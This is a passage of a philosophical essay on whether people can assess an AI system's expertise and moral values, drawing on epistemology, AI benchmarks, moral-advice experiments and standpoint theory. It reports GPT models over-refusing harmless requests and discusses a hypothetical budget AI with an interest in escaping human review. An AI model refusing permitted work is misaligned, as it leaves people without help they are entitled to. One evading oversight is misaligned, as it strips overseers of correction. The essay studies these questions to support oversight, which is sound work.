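In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) rejects the general principle that a dependent opinion adds nothing, and says that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Some cases support Coady. If a hundred doctors each compare several textbooks and all choose the same one, their agreement is evidence for that textbook, even though they now take their opinions from it, because they would have been less likely to choose a bad book. In Goldman's formula, the last ratio would then be greater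 than 1.

Even so, the copies of the budget AI did not compare several systems and choose to follow this one. If other health services had done so, their choice would be real evidence, but much weaker evidence if most of them had bought the system because others had. Economists call it an information cascade when each person follows those who went before, so that a large majority may rest on the judgement of the first few. Coady uses such cascades to explain what is right in Goldman's principle, while giving a qualified defence of siding with the majority.

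### Appraisals and interests

A novice can also ask third parties how good an expert is. The answer is often a degree or professional post for a person, and usually a test score for an AI system. Other AI systems may have assigned that score. In *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a set of 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, four AI models grade the proposed solutions without reference solutions. Graders that share a blind spot with the system they are grading are likely to miss the same errors.

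Graders can also underrate a system. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of 100 questions from the physics test PHYBench. The model had up to five attempts at each question, and 56 questions were still marked wrong. The auditors attributed only 3 of these to the model, 13 to errors in the test, and 40 to errors by the grader. They could find these errors because people can work out the answers to physics problems again.

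The fourth source, evidence of interests and bias, is often easier for a novice to use. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. The researchers may not have lied, since an interest can distort an honest judgement.

The budget AI has a stake in whether the panel accepts its claim. If the panel decides that it cannot judge the AI's values, the AI's recommendations will go through unchecked, and more money will go to whatever it tends to choose. This is true whether or not the AI wants anything in the way a person does. The AI's developer also gains if customers stop raising objections.

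This is a reason to give less weight to the AI's word on this point, but it doesn't make the claim false or automatically favour the other side. The second AI's developer may profit from a rival's failure, and senior doctors may want to keep their discretion. If both sides have similar interests, a novice learns little from comparing those interests. The panel would do better to get evidence from people who gain nothing either way, such as statisticians from outside the health service.

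### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence for judging experts. Once novices have verified some experts by their results, they can also reasonably give some trust to the people those experts trained or recommend.

Huang's *Track Records* shows how even complete and accurate records can mislead. In a computer simulation, a community of scientists estimates how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once, revises their estimate with varying amounts of error, and predicts the next toss. Everyone can see everyone else's past predictions. In one version, the scientists learn only from their own tosses, while in the other they also move their estimates towards those of the scientists with the best records.

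In the second version, average accuracy was lower, and a scientist's standing in the community was a much poorer guide to that scientist's accuracy. At the start, some scientists had good records by luck, and the others adopted their opinions. Soon everyone believed much the same thing, so further predictions hardly distinguished the good scientists from the bad. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before consulting the records. It improved less when half of them chose their informants at random. Huang notes that a similar model by other researchers gave more hopeful results, partly because its scientists were slow to learn whom to trust.

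Huang's model is about experts judging each other, but the panel could make the same mistake. If its reviewers adopt the AI's view after a few good forecasts, their own forecasts will soon resemble the AI's, and comparing them will no longer show who is better. The reviewers should write down their forecasts before they see the AI's, and wait until the AI has a long record before relying on it.

A more basic limit is that many fields produce few predictions that a novice can check. Grundmann, in a later paper also called *Experts*, counts history, politics and philosophy among them. Even where a novice can check the results, they may not show whether the expert made the right decision. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, gives the example of a mechanic who replaces brake pads. If the new pads work well, the mechanic is good at fitting them, but the old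 ones may not have needed replacing. Similarly, finding the 300 cancers would confirm the AI's forecast, but not its choice of which programme to close.

### Whether to abandon the problem

Levy thinks philosophers should stop trying to solve Goldman's problem. In lasting disputes, such as the one over climate change, both sides have skilled speakers and people with impressive credentials, and each accuses the other of bias. To tell whether climate scientists agree because of the evidence or because of groupthink, a novice has to know how far scientists in that field ought to rely on one another, and knowing that takes expertise. Levy compares such a novice to an expert who speaks confidently about somebody else's field.

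Levy accepts that people use Goldman's criteria and that the criteria sometimes help. But he thinks people can use them only to extend trust they already have. For example, people who trust universities will trust someone with a university degree. Someone who starts out trusting a bad source can check credentials, funding and records just as carefully and still believe the wrong people. So Levy would rather change the environment, for example by making reliable news sources more prominent, than give novices better advice.

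This objection is serious for a single citizen in a public controversy, but a panel with authority over an AI system can do more. It can demand forecasts, have outsiders check the results, and refuse to extend the AI's role until those results are in. Levy says that when a track record is easy to read, people have usually used it already and the dispute is over. That helps explain why old disputes survive, but a new AI has only begun to build a track record.

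Grundmann's position lies between Goldman's and Levy's. He agrees with Levy that skill in debate does not indicate expertise. He also thinks that relying on agreement among experts is circular, because the novice must first know who the experts are. But he argues that laypeople can know how science selects its members. When it works properly, science requires training or talent, encourages open competition and rewards critical thinking. Laypeople can therefore presume that scientists have some expertise, and trust what most of them agree on, until they learn that the selection has gone wrong. Levy could reply that noticing such a failure also takes expertise, though Grundmann thinks journalists can help.

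Neither view gives the panel much reason to trust the budget AI's values. Those values came from training by a company, and AI companies compete mainly for customers. The values did not have to survive criticism from a community of independent moral thinkers. The panel can still use one test from Grundmann, who treats signs of dishonesty or bias as a reason not to trust a supposed expert, even though their absence doesn't make anyone an expert. If the AI misreports its figures, the panel can lower its trust in the AI without needing a theory of ethics.

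### When the experts were wrong

In physics, an AI has recently given right answers where experts had given wrong ones. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from theoretical physicists. Each has an answer that is easy to check but hard to guess, and a typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them without human hints, using web search and programming tools, at an average cost of under three dollars.

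The model's score looked lower at first because the researchers thought it had also made mistakes in several other problems. When they looked more closely and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. Once the specialists corrected them, the model's answer proved right in every case.

This is strong evidence of skill. The answers were numbers that are hard to guess, and as far as the researchers know, none was publicly available. The specialists also had some interest in defending their own work, which makes their admission that they were wrong more credible. People who know no physics can rely on that admission, just as Goldman suggests that novices can rely on verified experts to appraise others.

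The case is also evidence against assuming that people cannot judge an AI just because it is better than they are. The specialists had not found the right answers themselves, but they could recognise them once the disagreement led them to recheck their calculations. Before that, the researchers had judged correct answers wrong because they differed from the specialists' solutions. An overseer who disagrees with an AI should therefore check both their own reasoning and the AI's for mistakes before deciding which is wrong.

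The results justify trust only in the model's calculations. Chandra and colleagues ran each test only once and graded only final answers. Checks that start from a disagreement between the specialist and the model will also miss any errors they share. *PHYRD* (2026), which presents another set of physics problems, warns that numerical agreement alone does not show that an argument is valid. In its tests, models with tools made far fewer calculation errors than models without them, but about as many conceptual errors.

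### From physics to values

The specialists and the model could settle their disagreements by redoing a calculation, but the AI and the panel have no such calculation for weighing one group of patients against another. So the panel may never be able to check the AI's statement that the closure was right, even after it has counted the cancers and the deaths. Ethics may even be what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a cognitive island, a field in which only experts can tell who is an expert.

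Success in physics also provides almost no evidence about a system's values. An AI with terrible values could solve the same 49 problems, because correct calculations are useful for almost any purpose. The result is about as probable if the AI's values are bad as if they are good, so the ratio in Goldman's formula is close to 1.

Even within physics, a system that calculates almost perfectly may still be a poor judge of what is worth calculating. Chandra and colleagues say that AI agents do not seem to share physicists' "taste" in problems. When they asked agents to suggest new problems, the agents dwelt on details that a physicist might find uninteresting. The researchers stress that this is an impression from experience, and other physicists may have a different one.

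So a further argument would have to connect the AI's proven abilities with the ability to weigh lives well, and part of that argument can be made. Moral judgements often depend on facts and on treating similar cases alike, and an AI may be good at finding mistakes in both. Suppose it points out that the panel's objection counts some patients twice, or that the panel closed a similar programme last year without complaint. The panel can check these claims and may find that it was wrong, as the physicists did. If that happens often, the panel has good reason to take the AI's criticisms seriously.

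But two people can have the facts right, treat similar cases alike, and still give different weight to the sickest patients. If the AI persuades the reviewers to adopt its weighting, they may have recognized a moral truth, or the AI may only be persuasive. The physicists could use their calculations to check whether what they had been persuaded of was true. The panel would need a comparable way to check ethical claims.

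## Whether people can recognise a better moral judge than themselves

The physicists could redo a calculation, but a reviewer who disagrees with the budget AI about how to weigh lives can only think again, with the same moral judgement that the AI calls inadequate. If it takes good moral judgement to recognise good moral judgement, nobody who judges worse than the AI could tell that the AI judges better. Philosophers have debated this problem for human advisers, and experiments now show how people respond to moral advice from AI.

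### The credentials problem

Cholbi (2007), in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem*, argued that even if moral experts exist, nobody who needs one can find one. By a moral expert he means someone who very reliably gives correct moral advice. The argument runs as follows:

1. What a moral expert has to offer is good moral advice, backed by good moral reasons.
2. Telling good moral advice and reasons from bad ones takes moral expertise, because there is no test that people without it could use.
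3. So non-experts cannot tell who the moral experts are.
4. Moral experts can tell, but they do not need another expert's advice.
5. So nobody who needs a moral expert can identify one.

The argument doesn't apply to surgery, because patients and their families can see who recovers, while nobody can see in the same way that moral advice was correct.

Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, argues that experts never need each other. If two quantum physicists disagree, each can use their own knowledge to check what the other says, so neither has to take it on trust. A lawyer with a case of her own should hire another lawyer, but Cholbi says her personal interest makes her less reliable, so she is not really an expert in that case.

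If Cholbi is right, the panel cannot judge whether the AI weighs lives well. But it also has no reason to defer to the AI, because it cannot know that the AI is a moral expert. The company that trained the AI cannot know this either, unless its own staff are moral experts.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath makes the related point that ethics has nothing like an eye exam to show whose moral judgement is faulty. Nguyen discusses this at length in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*. An optician can test a patient's sight because they agree about which letters are on the chart, but people who disagree about closing the rare-disease programme have no agreed answers to test each other against. McGrath is asking for more than Cholbi, who wants to know whether one person could find a moral expert for private use, because she is looking for a check that both sides in a dispute would accept.

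### Cognitive islands

Nguyen points out that in some fields, such as air-conditioner repair, ordinary adults can see whether an expert has succeeded. In other fields, which he calls *subtle*, only people with training can tell good work from bad. Most people can't tell a good proof in number theory from gibberish, for example.

People can still have good reason to trust experts in a subtle field if that field is linked to one they can check. Few people can assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors work. A cognitive island is a subtle field with no such link. Nguyen thinks ethics and aesthetics are likely examples but doesn't insist on either.

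People also seem to need good judgement about weighing lives to recognise it in others. An AI's accurate forecasts do not show that it gives the right weight to different lives, and nothing visibly fails when it gets this wrong. A bridge may collapse if its engineers get the physics wrong, but a health service that gives too little weight to severe illness can run smoothly for decades. Patients who lose their treatment will protest, but this does not show that the decision was wrong, because they might also protest against a justified closure.

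### Advice for people who already know something

Cholbi's argument works for someone who knows nothing about ethics. Nguyen replies that hardly anyone who seeks moral advice is in that position. Most people are partial experts, with some moral judgement and some need of help. Cholbi himself later wrote that few people are unaware of the moral presumptions against deceiving and harming others. Nguyen uses invented cases to show how partial experts can find experts better than themselves.

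In *Blind Spot*, a man knows that his moral judgement is good in general but poor on matters of race. His friend Jed judges well wherever the man can check. When Jed says that the man's planned Halloween costume is insensitive, the man can't see the problem, but he trusts Jed and goes as Thor instead. He assumes that someone with good judgement on other moral questions will probably have it on this one too.

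That assumption is riskier with an AI. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes a test of whether models' preferences are coherent. His research group took 100 statements and wrote seven versions of each, increasing the feature that made it worth choosing from one version to the next. Models then chose repeatedly between these versions and unrelated statements. A model with coherent preferences should choose a statement more often as that feature grows. The best models scored between 70 and 80 percent, while a model without the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant scored 10 percent. The models seemed more coherent on subjects close to that training. Lazar suspects that the character developers give a model may not extend far beyond such subjects, but he has not yet tested this. If he is right, an AI could give excellent advice about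 honesty at work and still be unreliable on rare diseases. The panel should therefore rely on the reasoning in *Blind Spot* only if it has checked the AI on closely related questions.

In *Explainer*, Judith shares a friend's moral intuitions and can explain them much better than the friend can. Similarly, a reviewer on the panel might feel that closing the rare-disease programme would be wrong, although last year's closure seemed acceptable, and be unable to explain the difference. The AI might then point out that last year's patients had another treatment. If the reviewer recognises this as the reason for the unease, the AI has shown that it understands the reviewer's values. However, it may not share them, just as a political strategist can explain what voters care about without caring about it.

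These cases leave a difficulty that Nguyen calls the agreement problem. If people rate advisers by how often the advisers agree with them, an adviser can match their judgement but never appear to exceed it, because every disagreement will look like the adviser's mistake.

*Challenger* is Nguyen's most important answer. A student's academic adviser, Scott, keeps questioning the student's considered views with new arguments. On reflection, the student usually finds these arguments better than the reasons behind the old view, and gives that view up. The student relies on their own judgement throughout. But the better arguments keep coming from Scott, and the student's earlier views come to look naive, so the student has good reason to think Scott is the better judge.

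Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, gives a reason to think people can recognise a better moral judge than themselves. They already regard themselves as better judges after careful preparation. Someone deciding how much to give to charity may gather facts, compare similar cases, look for bias and talk to others. They would have no reason to do this unless they expected to judge better afterwards. Often they can then say exactly what was wrong with their first reaction, such as a consideration they had missed. If people can recognise improvement in their own judgement, they can also notice when someone else repeatedly causes it.

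### Testing the budget AI as a challenger

The panel could turn *Challenger* into a procedure. Whenever the reviewers object to a recommendation, they write down their view and their reasons before reading the AI's argument. They then discuss the argument without the AI, wait a month and vote again. If they objected to 20 recommendations over two years, changed their minds about 12, and could say each time what they had overlooked, they would have evidence that the AI judges such questions better than they did at first.

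That outcome would also count against the AI's claim. The AI would be right that it was the better judge but wrong that people could not tell, because the reviewers would have used their own judgement to find out, as the student did with Scott.

The procedure works only if the reviewers are less likely to accept bad arguments than good ones. Suppose they accept 80 percent of good arguments and 40 percent of bad ones. They are then twice as likely to accept an argument if it is good, so each acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the AI's arguments being good. If the reviewers' errors are independent, ten acceptances have a combined ratio of 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 1,000, which is overwhelming evidence. But if they accept 70 percent of bad arguments, the ratio for each acceptance is only 8/7, and the combined ratio for ten is about 4, which is weak evidence.

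Outsiders could estimate these rates by mixing deliberately flawed arguments with the AI's own. For example, they could write an argument that counts some patients twice, or one that uses a principle in one paragraph and contradicts it in the next. This would measure how well the reviewers detect errors of fact and logic. It would reveal less about whether they can detect a bad weighting of lives, because there is no agreed list of bad weightings to plant.

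### Whether good reasons do the persuading

In *Challenger*, the student changes his mind because the arguments are good. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested whether AI moral advice works this way. Participants used a 100-point slider, running from a selfish option to a generous one, to say what someone should do in everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online.

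In the first study, 189 people in Britain read advice written by GPT-4o. The researchers told some that it came from the AI and others that it came from a philosopher. Participants who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read generous advice. Participants found the philosopher more trustworthy when the advice was generous, but the stated source did not significantly change how much the advice influenced their answers.

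In the second study, 490 people tried out an AI adviser before it advised them on a dilemma. For half of them, the researchers had instructed it to be useless. When one participant asked what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share, the AI recommended daily sessions of interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. People who had seen such answers trusted the AI much less, but its advice on the dilemma changed their answers about as much as it did for people who had seen only good advice. This is evidence against the idea that people will give a moral adviser weight according to its track record.

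In the third study, all 663 participants received a recommendation to choose the selfish option, with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated if their owners sell them too cheaply. The recommendation without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option, and good reasons did not significantly increase this shift. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way, though the researchers had not predicted this effect and advise caution about it. Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow moral advice from an AI as long as it seems good enough.

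The study may understate the power of good arguments. Its "good" reasons argued for acts like breaking a promise to make $100, and participants in the first study had rated selfish advice 39 out of 100 on average, compared with 79 for generous advice. A study of this size could also miss a small advantage for good reasons. The participants also answered within a single session, with nothing at stake, whereas the student in *Challenger* reflects first.

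Still, the panel can't assume that its reviewers changed their minds because the AI's arguments were good. It can test this with the same method, by showing reviewers only the AI's verdict for a random selection of disputed recommendations, and both the verdict and the argument for the rest. If reviewers changed their minds equally often in both cases, something other than the arguments would be persuading them.

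### Why high ratings do not show good judgement

Other researchers asked people to rate AI moral advice, and the AI usually did well. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that 299 American adults preferred GPT-4's moral evaluations to human ones when they didn't know which were which. University students wrote the human evaluations, so the comparison was not a demanding one.

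Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o with a stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". They asked 900 people to rate Appiah's and GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. Scientific American reported that the raters found GPT-4o's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct". According to The Decoder, the ratings differed significantly on every quality except nuance.

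The word "perceived" in the title matters because the raters had no answer key and could report only how good the advice seemed to them. Style affects this impression. A published reply to Aharoni and colleagues is titled *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. Researchers can try to remove differences in style. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* tried this by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. But raters who see two answers in the same style still have to use their own moral judgement to choose between them.

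An AI cannot use ratings that favour GPT-4o's moral advice over Appiah's to support the claim that people are unable to judge its values. Those ratings are evidence that GPT-4o's advice was morally better only if the raters could tell which advice was better, and if they could, then ordinary people can recognise a good moral adviser.

An experiment with professional philosophers shows how hard such ratings are to interpret. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, had 586 people compare written analyses of 12 moral problems by philosophers, lay people and six language models. The raters did not prefer the philosophers to the lay people on any of the five skills the researchers asked about. This could mean either that philosophers are no better at moral reasoning than other people, contrary to what Lohmar argues, or that they are better and the raters couldn't see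 it, as Cholbi would predict.

### Testing the reasoning

Most tests of AI ethics do not closely examine the models' reasoning. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that evaluated language models' moral competence. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 75 percent compared these with a supposedly correct answer, often the majority view of a group of people. Only 48 percent asked the models to justify their verdicts.

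A test that rewards agreement with people cannot identify a better moral judge than people. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two GPT models' ratings of 60 situations with those of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated with the human ratings but clearly differed from them in 52 of the situations. Such differences would appear whether the models judged worse than people or better.

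Kilov and colleagues examined five steps of moral reasoning: picking out what matters in a situation, judging how much it matters, explaining why, reaching a conclusion, and noticing what further information would help. In their first experiment, on published moral problems, none of the six models did significantly worse than lay people on any step. GPT-4o did best overall. Its score for picking out what mattered implies that raters would prefer its answer to a lay person's about 58 percent of the time.

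The second experiment, which also included the philosophers, used new problems that buried the important facts among irrelevant details. Three models did significantly worse than lay people at picking out what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and its score implies raters would prefer its answer only about 41 percent of the time. The exact figures mean little, because both experiments depended on lay raters and the researchers selected the best human answers. The change between the experiments is more informative, because the published problems in the first had already left out irrelevant details, which made it easier to pick out what mattered.

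These models are now old. Lazar, who also worked on that study, reports that newer models picked out much the same moral features in 1,000 cases whether or not the researchers added distractions. Distractions therefore hardly affect the newer models, but a model that overlooked the same important fact in both versions of a case would also pass the test.

*MoReBench* (2025) avoids lay raters by using written criteria for good reasoning. It contains 1,000 moral scenarios with more than 23,000 criteria, and philosophers wrote most of the criteria. A model analyses a scenario, and a second model checks which criteria the analysis meets. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that analyses by three leading models scored between 68 and 72 percent on a sample of 100 scenarios. They then asked the models to write a list of criteria for each scenario, as the philosophers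 had done. The models' lists covered between 84 and 89 percent of the philosophers' lists.

Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44 percent of the philosophers' criteria were less general than the benchmark's own rules required. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. As with the physics problems, some of the models' apparent errors came from faults in the grading standard.

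However, listing considerations is easy. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, covered 86 percent of the philosophers' criteria, beating one of the leading models, although its own analyses scored only 54 percent. Zhu and Lazar also report that the models listed more than twice as many unique considerations as the humans did. But GPT-5.4, which had the highest ratio of any model, helped decide which considerations were unique. The extra considerations may also be trivial.

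These results give the panel good reason to ask the AI what the panel has overlooked. If the AI says that the closure would also end the training of the country's only specialists in the disease, the reviewers can easily see that this matters. But they cannot conclude that the AI gives each consideration the right weight, which is what they and the AI disagree about.

Good reasoning also does not show that a system has good values. Lazar distinguishes between understanding moral reasons and being disposed to act on them. His group asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, in cases where helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused nearly as often as they did when refusal was clearly justified. Lazar attributes this to their training rather than a lack of ability.

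The closest thing to McGrath's eye exam may be a test of coherence, such as the one with seven versions of each statement. People don't need moral insight to see that something is wrong if an AI gives a programme lower priority when the programme saves more lives and nothing else has changed. But such a test can only reveal faults, not show that a system judges well, because a system that consistently gave no weight to some patients' lives would pass it.

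### A credential that everyone accepts

If all these tests convince the reviewers, perhaps rightly, that the AI weighs lives better than they do, they will still have trouble convincing anyone who starts from different values. A patients' group that cares more about need could test several systems just as carefully and prefer another one. Nguyen calls a generally accepted way of identifying experts a public licence, and argues that a cognitive island cannot have one while people disagree substantially. McGrath's point therefore still holds after the reply to Cholbi. One person can have good grounds for trusting a moral adviser without being able to show this to everybody else.

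An AI can be useful to people on both sides without being accepted as a better moral judge. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, distinguishes strong moral experts, who know which moral view is correct, from weak ones, who know the main candidates and can work out what follows from each. Mintz-Woo thinks there is no reliable way to identify strong experts, but that moral philosophers are well placed to be weak ones. The budget AI could also be a weak expert. For example, it might point out that a rule of saving as many years of life as possible will usually favour the young over the old. The reviewers and the patients' group can both check that this follows, and then decide whether they still like the rule.

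### When flawed judgement picks flawed advisers

A more serious problem is that the reviewers' own values may be bad. Most of them might undervalue the lives of disabled people without realising it. If they try out three AI systems and keep the one whose arguments seem wisest, they will probably choose one that shares their bias. Its arguments would make them more confident, and they would rely on their own judgement even more the next time they choose an adviser.

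Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. It can develop when people choose advisers based on their own views, use those advisers to check the same views, and have no independent way to discover a mistake. It doesn't require anyone to be lazy or dishonest, or to turn the group against outsiders as the builders of other echo chambers do. The *Challenger* procedure would not prevent it, because people with bad values may find bad arguments convincing even after a month's reflection.

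People might avoid this problem by listening to everyone equally instead of choosing advisers. Nguyen cites computer models by the philosopher Bert Baumgaertner in which this policy led people towards the truth only if more confident people were also more often right. Without that assumption, it spread whichever beliefs were most entrenched. The assumption would be a poor one to make about language models, which can sound confident about almost anything.

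Nguyen concludes that runaway echo chambers are inevitable on cognitive islands. That seems too pessimistic for people whose moral judgement is more often right than wrong, since Nguyen accepts that they can use good advisers to improve it. People have also corrected terrible moral errors, including the acceptance of slavery.

The disagreement that rules out a public licence can also help the panel notice if it is in an echo chamber. An AI that persuades only reviewers who already leaned its way may just be reflecting their opinions. A shared bias is a less likely explanation if the AI also persuades people who started from very different values, including disabled patients and others who stand to lose from its recommendations. But this check would miss a bias that all human reviewers share.

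## Standpoint theory and the claim that a position makes people unable to know

On the position reading, the AI tells the panel that being human distorts how people see its values, so even reviewers who know what it favours and reason well would misjudge them. Philosophers have long debated, mostly under the name *standpoint theory*, whether a person's place in society can keep them from knowing something. The theory is about people, especially women and others with little power, but both the AI and the panel can draw arguments from it.

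Standpoint theory grew out of Hegel's account of master and slave, which suggested that people understand oppression better from the slave's side. Marx and Lukács applied the idea to workers, and feminists applied it to women from the 1970s, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* explains. The political philosopher Nancy Hartsock argued in 1983 that if two groups lead materially opposed lives, each group's view of society will invert the other's, and the ruling group's view will be "both partial and perverse". Her argument seems to favour the AI if the panel is the ruling group and the AI serves it.

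### Four theses

Tilton (2024) sorts the claims of standpoint theorists into four theses in *That's Above My Paygrade*, though not every theorist accepts all of them. One is the *situated knowledge thesis*, that what people know is partial and depends on their history, values and concepts. For example, one person approaching a building may see an entrance, while another, in a wheelchair, sees stairs and no ramp.

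According to the *inversion thesis*, people with less power have an advantage in knowing some important things. If you want to know whether a philosophy department is sexist, a woman who works there will probably give you a more accurate answer than a man.

The *achievement thesis* is that this advantage does not automatically give anyone a better understanding. Everyone has a perspective simply by being in a social position. A *standpoint*, in the technical sense, is a critical understanding of that position, which people have to work to reach, usually together.

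Finally, the *methodological imperative* is that at least some research should start from the lives of marginalised people. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, asked how politically guided research could produce less distorted results than research that aimed at neutrality. It does so partly by raising questions nobody had asked. Someone who starts from women's lives may ask, for instance, whether nature requires women with jobs to do the housework too. Archaeologists who paid attention to gender looked again at netting, basketry and skeletal remains, and the new evidence led them to re-examine established hypotheses.

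Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, adds that standpoint theorists agree in denying that all women share some essence and that oppressed people automatically know better. Wylie thinks only investigation can settle which features of a position matter for a given question. So to establish its claim, the AI would have to show that being human makes a difference to judging how to weigh lives, not just point out that the reviewers are human.

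### How having less power can help people know

The simplest mechanism is better evidence. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described Black women who worked as servants in white households as "outsiders within", who saw things the families hid from their equals. Wylie illustrates this with Blanche, a domestic worker in a detective novel. Her employers think she is stupid, so they don't hide anything from her, and she learns their murderous secrets.

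People with less power also have a stronger incentive to find out how an arrangement works when it harms them, while those who benefit may prefer not to know. Tilton also describes what she calls friction, the clash between a demeaning stereotype and people's own experience of themselves. This clash gives them evidence that the stereotype is false and a reason to look for a better account.

New concepts can also help people notice patterns. In *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, Toole (2023) gives the example of colorism, or prejudice in favour of lighter skin. Someone who has this concept may notice a pattern that others overlook, that light-skinned Black actresses appear on magazine covers more often than dark-skinned ones. Once someone explains the concept, anyone can check the pattern by counting covers.

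Toole uses a standard example from the philosophy of disagreement to make the idea of an advantage more precise. Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. If they have been right equally often in the past, neither is better placed to know. But if one has drunk too much, or guessed without looking at the bill, the other is more likely to be right. Toole therefore counts people as having an advantage on a question if they are more likely to answer it correctly, because they have more evidence or handle the evidence better.

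These two advantages may belong to different people. If the friend who saw the bill also drank too much, that friend should read out the prices and let the other add them up. This possibility matters for a panel that hears from both an AI and patients.

### From a disadvantage to an inability

None of these mechanisms makes it impossible for anyone to know anything. To get that conclusion, a standpoint theorist needs what Tilton calls the *strong epistemic disadvantage thesis*: people in a dominant position cannot escape important ignorance about the oppression of others. Tilton rejects the thesis, but reconstructs the argument for it as follows:

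1. Only people in a marginalised position can achieve the corresponding standpoint.
2. People without that standpoint face strong limits on what they can know about important matters.
3. So people in a dominant position face such limits.

Tilton gives the philosopher Kate Manne as an example of someone who accepts the conclusion. In *Down Girl*, a book about misogyny, Manne concentrated on women in a social position like her own, and wrote that if she went further she would inevitably make a mess of it.

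Several theorists have defended the first premise. Sharon Crasnow wrote that marginalisation is necessary but not sufficient for the special knowledge a standpoint gives, and Phoebe Friesen and Jordan Goldstein agree. Hartsock thought that people in some positions cannot see the real relations between people, however good their intentions. Collins called Black women's angle of vision "unavailable to others", but in the same book she denied that only Black women can produce Black feminist thought. The premise is attractive because it makes marginalisation important without implying that every marginalised person knows better.

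Tilton answers this claim by comparing two white American feminists of the 1970s. In 1975, Susan Brownmiller argued that rape is a means of social control, an important insight. But she also relied on the racist myth that Black men are especially likely to rape, and the Black philosopher Angela Davis criticised her for it. Gerda Lerner had already attacked that myth in 1972 and connected it to a second myth, about the sexual morals of Black women. Being white may have made Brownmiller's mistake more likely, but not inevitable, since Lerner was also white and avoided it.

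One such case refutes the claim that nobody in a dominant position can understand. It also suggests how people can learn what they haven't learned from their own lives. Lerner wrote that Black women had seen the connection between the two myths very clearly, and she could learn from what they had said and done about it.

The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus makes a more general argument. Women live in very different circumstances, yet they can develop an understanding of sexism that covers women unlike themselves. If so, a man's different circumstances shouldn't prevent him from understanding it either. This argument is weaker than the example of Lerner, because people who can bridge a smaller difference may not be able to bridge a larger one.

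Someone could instead keep the first premise and weaken the second. On Quill Kukla's view, as Tilton describes it, only disabled people have some kinds of knowledge about how a building obstructs them, because that knowledge comes from using the building with a disabled body. But others can still understand the society they live in. Tilton objects that this turns a standpoint into ordinary experience, like a mechanic's experience with cars. One could also say that anyone can reach the same critical understanding, but that it counts as a standpoint only when marginalised people have it. Tilton finds this arbitrary. The choice between these views hardly matters for the panel, because on all of them people in a dominant position can learn what they need to know.

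### The work of achieving a standpoint

Toole compares learning to see what one's position hides with professional training, using Goldman's account of what makes someone an expert. A patient with a flushed face and a racing heart may suspect a panic attack, while a doctor with the same information infers high blood pressure. In *consciousness-raising*, people meet to compare their experiences, look for patterns and name them. Toole argues that this gives them more evidence and frees their reasoning from the beliefs that made their treatment seem natural.

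Toole concludes that marginalisation is necessary for some advantages but neither necessary nor sufficient for having a standpoint. A man who has never experienced sexism can learn about it from testimony and observation, and go through the same training. A woman may experience sexism and still accept a sexist explanation of it.

The work is difficult. The philosopher Mariana Ortega describes white feminists who read and cite women of colour, sincerely want to understand them, and still misunderstand them without noticing. Tilton takes this seriously, but replies that standpoints come in degrees and that talking with people corrects mistakes that reading alone does not. She also thinks that people without a standpoint can fairly easily find out whether someone else has done the work. The panel could therefore check whether a reviewer has met patients and read their accounts. But that wouldn't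 prove that the reviewer had understood them, and Toole concedes that standpoint theorists still struggle to identify who has achieved a standpoint.

Liam Kofi Bright thinks this difficulty is a reason to drop the achievement thesis. He worries that an educated elite will decide what counts as achievement, so that achieving a standpoint comes to mean agreeing with academics. He proposes that a group's standpoint is the view that would win a majority vote among the marginalised people the question affects.

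Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, defends the achievement thesis with an invented case. Elsabeth, a student who uses a wheelchair, has to wait for lifts and for people to open doors for her. When her college sends a survey about access, she can list specific improvements, whereas Janie, who takes the stairs, replies that things seem fine. Milanovich thinks Elsabeth has an advantage but not yet a standpoint. She would develop one by working out with others why the college is like this, whether her shame comes from other people's attitudes, and who else has related problems. A majority vote would leave these questions unasked and would count any false beliefs that members of the group had absorbed about themselves.

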